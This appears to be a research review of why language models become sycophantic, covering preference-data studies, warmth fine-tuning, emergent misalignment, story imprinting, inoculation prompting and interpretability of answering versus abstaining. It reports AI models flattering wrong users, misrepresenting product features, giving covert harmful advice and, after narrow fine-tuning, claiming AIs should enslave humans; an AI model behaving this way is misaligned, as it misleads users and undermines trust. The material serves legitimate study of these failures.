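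Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo 3 7B base, without SFT, kept more of the base model's pattern. For these models, the base model's map removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error with plain speaker labels, and between 5% and 76% in the chat format. Skipping SFT may therefore preserve more of the base model's behaviour, though the result varied a lot with the training tasks and the format.

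A developer who tests one model built on Llama can't assume that another has the same weak points. Huang and Cai tried to identify the fifth of questions on which pressure most affected Tülu 3 70B. A list made from the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, while one made from a sibling model was 50% correct. A random list would be 20% correct.

### What the three explanations gain and lose

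Deference gives the most support to the view that pretraining supplies the behaviour. Deference appeared in every base model that Yao and colleagues tested, and its order mostly survived post-training. The sycophancy vectors from early in Olmo 3's pretraining are also consistent with this view. But a base model's behaviour reveals little about which questions the finished assistant will give way on. A defender of the view could reply that different kinds of post-training select different characters, but that explains the results only after the fact.

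The approval view correctly predicts a jump at preference training in Olmo 3, but in OLMo 2 the largest change comes with SFT, and in Tülu 3, DPO reduces capitulation. Even the jump in Olmo 3 fits this view poorly, because models wrote the answers and no human preference for agreement was needed. The view's covariance formula, from Shapira and colleagues, can still apply where its account of human raters fails, because the formula doesn't depend on why a behaviour goes with a high reward.

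The account based on prediction statistics and grading does not directly predict how models respond to objections. It does help explain why post-training makes answers firmer, since a reward for correctness favours certainty. De Marez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training to reduce overconfidence could also reduce the lead that right answers have over wrong ones, so a better-calibrated model might flip more often.

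To separate the explanations, researchers could repeat the last phase of one model's pretraining with and without dialogue, then give both versions the same post-training. They could also vary whether the SFT examples show an assistant conceding. Some preference pairs could come from equally capable teacher models that give way at different rates, and others from people who do or don't favour agreement. Each version would need the same tests, which would cover both its own answers and planted ones, use both bare objections and stated opinions, and include a neutral turn as a control.

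The pretraining view would be much stronger if dialogue in pretraining were enough to make a model give way when a user objects without giving a reason. The approval view would be much stronger if models gave way more often only when raters favoured agreement. Imitation would be the better explanation if, without any such preference among raters, how often a model gave way depended on which of several equally capable teachers it learned from. Testing this by repeating only the last phase of pretraining would take far less compute than training each version from scratch.

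## Do human raters reward agreement?

The approval view is correct only if raters, or the AI judges that replace them, prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. Blank and colleagues showed that capitulation can increase without this preference, so an increase alone doesn't show that raters have it. Public preference data do show that raters favour agreement with users who are wrong, but the preference is small and varies between datasets. Much of the raters' apparent preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right.

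### The original evidence

The usual evidence for the approval view comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowdworkers' comparisons, and used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a crowdworker would choose an answer, holding the others equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

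Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. The regression did not account for whether the user's beliefs were correct, so some of the effect could come from raters preferring answers that confirmed correct beliefs.

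The researchers therefore also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

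The researchers made this test deliberately hard by picking the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts as each agreeing answer. The crowdworkers were also judging somebody else's misconception. Their mistakes show that people struggle to check a persuasive answer, which is one part of the approval view, but they don't show that people like being agreed with.

### Separating deserved agreement from flattery

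*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) took account of whether the user was right. A language model, used as a grader, labels each claim in a user's message, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's response to each claim on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules combine the label and the rating to flag inappropriate agreement, where the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

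Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that the majority accepted, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is. The three discussed their conflicting labels before settling them, so the final labels understate how much they initially disagreed. On another 99 examples, the grader matched the agreed verdict of five experts 92 times. Two other language models often labelled individual answers differently from the grader, but under their labels, preferred answers were also more agreeable on average in every dataset.

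The team graded about 42,000 examples from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two answers, usually from different models. Community Alignment contains choices among four answers by people in five countries, and the team split each choice into pairs. The table compares the preferred answer with the rejected one.

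| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in agreeability, points | Gap in inappropriate agreement, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The last column matters most for the approval view, and its figures are much smaller. Raters also avoided answers that wrongly challenged the user. In Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were 4.1 points less likely than rejected ones to do so, about twice the gap in inappropriate agreement. Some of the preference for agreeable answers is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

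The gap in agreeability also depends on the type of claim. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or other people, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The 23.4-point gap is the study's best evidence for the approval view, because it suggests that people who misjudge a personal conflict vote for the answer that takes their side. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category near that minimum would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

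The preference for agreement also depends on what the user seems to want. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the preferred answers were slightly less agreeable than the rejected ones, by 3.5 points. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answers were still 6.7 points more agreeable in such cases.

### Why the datasets differ

Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters favour agreement most when they judge replies to their own messages, as Chatbot Arena's voters do. The large gap on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture. But the gap in inappropriate agreement across all claims was no larger in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF. The datasets also cover different subjects, so comparing them is a weak test of the conjecture.

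For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) asked a single model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", because separately sampled answers tend to be alike. When 21 models each wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included an answer that reflected traditional values. The new instruction raised this to 60%.

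If every answer a rater sees flatters the user, we can't tell from their choice whether they would have preferred a correction. The number of ties in agreeability therefore depends partly on the models that wrote the answers. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, so the gap is larger in HH-RLHF only because it has fewer ties. In Community Alignment the more agreeable answer won only 52% of the time, so ties don't explain why the preference is so weak there. Language doesn't explain it either, since the gap was just 0.7 points in the English part of the dataset.

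### Gentle wording and mistaken premises

Most requests for personal advice contain no claim that a grader could mark as false, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how far an answer protects the user's self-image in *Social Sycophancy*. They compared the answers that raters preferred and rejected for 1,404 advice requests from three preference datasets. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept a questionable premise or to suggest ways of coping where the user needed to act.

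The final version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that preference datasets reward this kind of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it reports across four datasets as small, which agrees with their own results. But the finished models validated the user's feelings in 72% of their answers to open-ended advice questions, compared with 22% for people. A slight preference among raters could explain this gap of 50 percentage points only if training greatly amplified that preference.

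Much of the difference probably arises before preference training. Yang and colleagues followed three open model families through training and found that emotional validation and indirectness jumped during supervised fine-tuning in all three. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons between models and tests, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yet in all three families, the preferred answers activated an internal sycophancy direction more strongly than the rejected ones.

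SFT and preference data activated that direction about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT. Yang and colleagues therefore think SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy. But Blank and colleagues found that DPO can train a model to capitulate even when few of the answers do, so that comparison may understate the influence of preference pairs.

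Raters could also influence SFT indirectly, because many of the example answers were written by other language models that had been through preference training. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate dataset of human preferences. It activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT data or the preference data did. This result doesn't suggest that human choices are the source of the sycophancy, but it comes from only one dataset.

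### When a written rubric replaces the rater

An AI judge usually follows a rubric, a written description of a good answer, and a developer can accidentally write one that rewards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to have this effect. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second set of rubrics rewarded the opposite of each value, which for social harmony was a willingness to disagree and correct.

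The team then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, by reinforcement learning, with a judge scoring each copy's answers using one rubric. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral rubric. The difference between the first two groups was 2.95 percentage points, and it had the same direction for all 20 values.

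This controlled experiment shows that a judge's instructions can make a model more sycophantic. But the effect is modest, given that some of the rubrics came close to requiring flattery and their counterparts required correction. The team had also searched 3,602 values for ones likely to increase sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the difference was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as clinical precision. Empathy in a rubric is therefore a risk mainly when the rubric defines it as agreeing with the user.

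### Can a small preference have a large effect?

Shapira and colleagues' formula shows how training could turn a slight preference into a large change. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the only one flagged for inappropriate agreement in 8.8% of pairs, and the rejected answer was the only one flagged in 6.4%. When just one answer was flagged, raters therefore chose it 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of

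$$\log\frac{8.8}{6.4}\approx 0.32$$

The same calculation gives 0.21 for Chatbot Arena and 0.015 for Community Alignment. A higher $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If a reward model learned exactly these gaps and nothing else affected the reward, a model that started out agreeing inappropriately 30% of the time would change as follows.

| Source of the preference | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ |
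|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 37% | 68% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 35% | 56% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 30% | 32% | 33% |

So a weak preference for agreement can in principle be enough to teach a model to agree. But accuracy, tone and completeness also affect the reward. Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring corrections can outweigh a slight average advantage for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model could either increase or reduce agreement with users. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their opinions. Whether agreement increases therefore depends on the starting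 model and the method as well as on the raters.

Their strongest selection chose from 4,096 answers to each misconception, generated by a model instructed to be sycophantic. Picking the answer with the highest reward reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the user. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false answer above an available truthful one, an error that more optimisation against the same reward would not fix.

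The rubric experiment shows amplification over time. The difference between the two sets of models grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It had not levelled off by then, so longer training might have widened it further. Even so, neither these runs nor the open models that Yang and colleagues followed come close to the larger figures in the table. The GPT-4o update may have been an exception.

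A direct test would be to train the same model on each of the three human datasets, at several strengths of optimisation, and measure inappropriate agreement after each run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the raters' choices but did not train models on them. So far, the evidence supports the view that approval contributes to sycophancy, but gives little reason to think it is the main source.

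### More agreement without more training

A model can also become more sycophantic after training. Many assistants place a stored profile of the user, or earlier conversations, before a new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this context affected 14 models, using 3,298 messages from fictional people. Each message pressed the model to accept a claim it should have questioned or qualified.

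Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29% on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. About 32,000 tokens of conversation that revealed details of a person's life raised the rate by around 2 points, even when that person was not the one asking. The same amount of mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. Placing that technical material between the profile and the question reduced the profile's effect to 3.87 points.

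The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, so a developer could make a product more sycophantic just by adding a memory feature. The experiment can't show where the models acquired this sensitivity to the user, because the team didn't test base models. The models may have learned in pretraining that people tailor their replies to the listener, or preference training may have rewarded them for doing so. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because real users reveal their views less plainly than the fictional ones, whose messages the researchers wrote to fit their profiles.

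## Can one trait be trained without changing others?

Developers often train an assistant to be friendlier or more helpful and expect its accuracy and honesty to stay the same. But if traits belong to a character, as the persona selection model holds, training one should also change others that accompany it in human writing. People soften hard truths to keep a friendship, so a model trained to sound like a friend might correct its users less. Traits have often changed together in experiments. Researchers disagree about why, and they have managed to change some traits without changing the others.

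### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its content. They fine-tuned five models on the new replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used only SFT, which involves no rater or reward model. They tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions, both before and after fine-tuning.

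Errors rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, a large increase given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

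The warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs. When a user said they believed something false, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7 points when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 points reflect extra agreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the warm models' additional errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and grade-school mathematics, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often, so training had not broadly weakened their guardrails. Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length reduced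 the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative control, "cold" fine-tuning, the researchers had the same replies rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style, then trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The conversations and fine-tuning itself therefore did little harm without the warmth. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, with no training, also made the models less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

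These results fit the persona view, since nothing in the training rewarded agreement. But all five models had already been through post-training. They could have learned to associate warmth with agreement from human writing, or from earlier raters who preferred a warm answer to a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues mention both possibilities. Repeating the experiment on base models would help tell these explanations apart.

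### Is warmth the cause?

Even with the cold control, the experiment lacked a model trained on the original replies with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

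| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical exam questions | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests. That is convincing for their models, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, tested only small models, and trained no cold version. In the earlier study, warm and cold versions of larger models differed even though they were trained on the same conversations, and a mismatch in subject matter can't explain that difference. The new study was also unlikely to detect an increase in sycophancy, because its models sided against the user's stated opinion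 only about 4% to 6% of the time before training.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples on subjects close to those in the tests. Training on warm replies to these examples changed each model's accuracy on the three tests by at most 3 points, so warmth doesn't have to make a model less accurate. But the models still became less honest under pressure. The Llama model's score on MASK, the honesty benchmark, fell from 50% to 27%, and the other two models' scores also fell.

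Another version used a warm tone only for emotional support. It was firm with users who wanted agreement, professional about medicine and direct about mathematics. In all three models, this version scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm one, although two models still scored below their starting points. Much of the training data came from the same sources as the tests, so the benefits might not extend to other subjects.

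The link between a pleasant manner and sycophancy also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models personas that differed in agreeableness. More agreeable personas made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B much more sycophantic, but had less effect on Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. All of these models probably learned the association from human writing, so their size or later training must affect how strongly they act on it.

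### Side effects of general preference training

The warmth studies trained a style on purpose. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested how ordinary preference training affects traits it doesn't target. They fine-tuned three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and a Llama model (7 billion) on the preferred answers from about 100,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF. They then trained one copy of each further by RLHF with PPO and another with DPO. The table shows the average relative change over the whole process.

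| Aspect | Change | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising immoral acts | 31% fewer misses | Improved at every stage |
| Toxic language | Negligible | None |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | SFT |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower | SFT |
| Leaking private information | 12% higher | PPO and DPO |

Three of the five aspects got worse, but some of the results may reflect the same change in the models. The stereotype test counts how often a model answers yes when asked whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement. The researchers suggest that training had made the models more inclined to agree with users. In the ethics test, a model has to say whether an act is against human morality, and every act is wrong, so "yes" is always correct. A model that had only learned to answer yes more often would appear both more prejudiced and more ethical. Adding innocent acts to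 the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

Models also score better on the privacy test if they refuse the user. The user shares private information, stresses that it must stay private, and then asks the model to reveal it. A more compliant model will leak more, even if training has taught it nothing about privacy in particular.

The researchers used influence functions to trace the changes to the training data. These functions estimate how much a model's loss on a test answer would change if one training example counted slightly more. For most aspects and stages, the average estimate matched the direction of the observed change, which suggests that many examples contributed. One example that may have contributed pairs a question about whether blonde people are really dumb with a reply that begins "Some stereotypes are well-founded, others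 are not."

The data also help explain why toxicity barely changed. About 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of rejected ones. SFT trains the model to copy the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO push it away from the rejected answers.

The researchers didn't remove the suspect examples and retrain, so their attribution remains an estimate. Blank and colleagues tried removing suspect examples and retraining to reduce capitulation, but it hardly helped.

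### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model to write insecure code can also change its other behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also began to praise Nazi ideology, recommend crimes and claim that AIs should enslave humans when asked harmless questions unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews and extends this experiment.

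They call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. These questions bring out the effect unusually well. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

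Training on secure code did not cause the change, so fine-tuning alone does not explain it. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not cause it either. Even training on the same insecure code had no such effect when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. Only the apparent intent differed. In persona terms, someone who supplies flawed code for a lesson is acting as a teacher, while hiding the flaws in a stranger's program is malicious.

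Betley, Tan and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment* that base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the template labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but less than 6% of the time when the labels were "User_1" and "User_2". The misbehaviour therefore depends heavily on who the model is supposed to be, which fits the view that training changes a character. The result also shows that emergent misalignment doesn't require earlier post-training.

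A result from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fits less well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced some misaligned answers, while training on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model somehow picked up malign intent from the examples. That may be right, but few people would have predicted that a model would link unpopular taste with malice.

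### Learning from characters in stories

The Assistant can pick up harmful behaviour from fictional characters in its training data. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

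The Assistant also acquired preferences that no character had put into words. In one set of stories, a character willingly helped with spreadsheets, while the narration described body language that suggested pleasure or distaste. The researchers then gave another model, Kimi-K2.6, a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories that suggested pleasure, 43% after neutral ones and 16% after stories that suggested distaste.

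The Assistant was more likely to adopt habits from characters who resembled it. The researchers gave helpful characters the habit of talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters the habit of talking about crows. They then swapped the habits to check that neither was easier to learn. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it adopted the dismissive characters' habit more often instead. The Assistant also copied characters who owned clothes and cups from elite universities more often than those who owned items from other universities (49.6% versus 21.7%), although the stories were otherwise the same.

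Resemblance matters, which supports the idea that a model treats the Assistant as one character among many. But the persona selection model describes training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is, and a story about an insulted adviser isn't obviously such evidence. Human writing also doesn't link being helpful with suddenly talking about bees, so fine-tuning can tie together traits that pretraining kept apart.

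The researchers propose that a habit learned in one context reappears wherever the network's internal state is similar enough. They haven't shown how much this matters in ordinary training, where stories make up a small part of the data. When they trained a base model on the stories mixed with other text, the difference between characters became much smaller.

### A shared trait or similar data?

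The spread could also come from internal mechanisms that many behaviours share. Nadaf looked for these in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same replies twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one, and derived a small set of directions from the difference in activations. The sets from four unrelated topics overlapped heavily. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. When Nadaf added the directions to the model without this fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

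This is good evidence that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the method didn't separate the two traits. Nadaf used a single model that had already been post-trained, so the experiment can't show that the directions came from pretraining.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features that could switch misalignment on and off in four open models, and traced these features to web documents about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did. The effect of resemblance reported in *Story Imprinting* may explain the difference, since a villain in a web story is unlike a helpful assistant.

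Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm in 12 experiments. When they instead prompted models to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Fine-tuning on harmful data therefore doesn't simply switch a model to the character it plays when told to be evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict which questions will draw misaligned answers.

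They also found that rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice was close to the one from bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but unrelated to the one from insecure code, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned, which a single "evil" direction shared by all such models can't explain.

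The strongest version of the persona view, in which one example of bad behaviour changes the whole character, therefore looks wrong. Training seems to spread a behaviour to situations that the network represents as similar, and the kind of person speaking is an important part of that representation. Similarity of topic and format alone doesn't explain the spread, because training on the same insecure code has different effects depending on whether the user asked for it.

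### Predicting and limiting the spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how strongly a model learns a trait in one subject and how often the trait appears in another. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers and compared the rates using

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

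The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. Common ways of restraining training, such as changing fewer independent parameters or penalising large ones, reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait.

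Updating only part of the network worked better for unsafe advice. When the researchers trained the model on medical questions and tested it on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. For example, suppose both versions give unsafe repair advice 20% of the time when half their medical answers are unsafe. When 90% of their medical answers are unsafe, the first would give unsafe repair advice about 49% of the time and the second about 36%.

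The method failed for sycophancy. A model that became sycophantic about law became about equally sycophantic about finance, security and sport, whichever layers the researchers trained. A developer who accidentally teaches sycophancy in one kind of conversation should therefore expect it in others.

Inoculation prompting separates traits more cleanly. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes that instruction when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English but often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

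The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, its loss on that word is 4.6. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the loss is only 0.05, so training puts little pressure on the model to make Spanish more likely in general. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still has to learn them. Consistent with this, instructions that mentioned code but not flaws did not prevent emergent misalignment. The explanation also fits the security class example, where the user's request makes the insecure code less surprising.

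Tan and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This worked for models trained on insecure code, on examples of cheating on tasks and on unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment when Anthropic used the technique in its own reinforcement learning, and notes that the company has started using it to train Claude.

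But the unwanted trait can remain in the model. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" still brought out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. *Conditional misalignment* reports that after a model was inoculated against playing Hitler, even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could bring that persona back. Mixing harmless data into the training set, or training on it afterwards, left similar triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt restores the behaviour more strongly the more similar its activations are to those of the inoculation prompt. Developers who use this technique should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the ones used in training, because ordinary questions could miss the trait.

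## Does a model know more than it says?

A model can give a false answer because it has no better one, or despite information in its activations that contradicts the answer. DeepSeek-V3 had probably never learned Adam Kalai's birthday, so honesty training could not have made it give the right date. By contrast, the assistant in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop learned to claim features that its own table listed as absent.

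When a model lacks a fact, it needs better data or a search. If it already has the fact, more facts won't help, and the developer has to change what the model does with it. For example, a model that flatters its users could search the web, find the right page and still agree with a user who is wrong. In many cases between these two, the model lacks the answer but its activations reflect this, so it already has the information it needs to write "I don't know".

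### Reading activations and changing them

To look for information that a model doesn't express, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They run the model on questions whose type they know, such as answerable and unanswerable ones, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. Then they fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

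is close to 1 for answerable questions and close to 0 for unanswerable ones. Here $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

A model may not use information that researchers can read from its activations. For example, activations probably reveal whether a question mentions a city, which seldom matters to whether the model should answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes. They can remove or amplify the output of one part of the network, or add a direction such as a persona vector. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

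### Answering or abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They tested ten post-trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, and others came with passages or documents that lacked the necessary information.

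They measured each model's preference before it wrote anything:

$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal C} z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal A} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ as the first token of the reply to question $x$. The set $\mathcal A$ contains tokens that open an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and $\mathcal C$ contains all the others. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

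The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.81), so the models' activations did reflect the difference. But the margin was still above zero for 11% of unanswerable questions in the best model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and for 41% in the worst, Gemma 3 4B.

In a transformer, the usual design for language models, attention heads carry information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's activations separately. Each part adds its output to a running total, so the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every part and trained the gates to widen the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. They treated a part as important if its gate stayed closed in the first run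 or open in the second.

In the median model, this picked out 5.2% of the parts, which the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. The parts that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. Even when a model abstained, the running total favoured an answer until about 80% of the way through the network, when later parts reversed it. When a model wrongly answered, the correction came even later and was too weak.

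The researchers next amplified each group of parts up to threefold. The table gives averages over all ten models.

| Intervention | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify the abstaining parts | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Amplify the answering parts | 41.8% | 21.0% |

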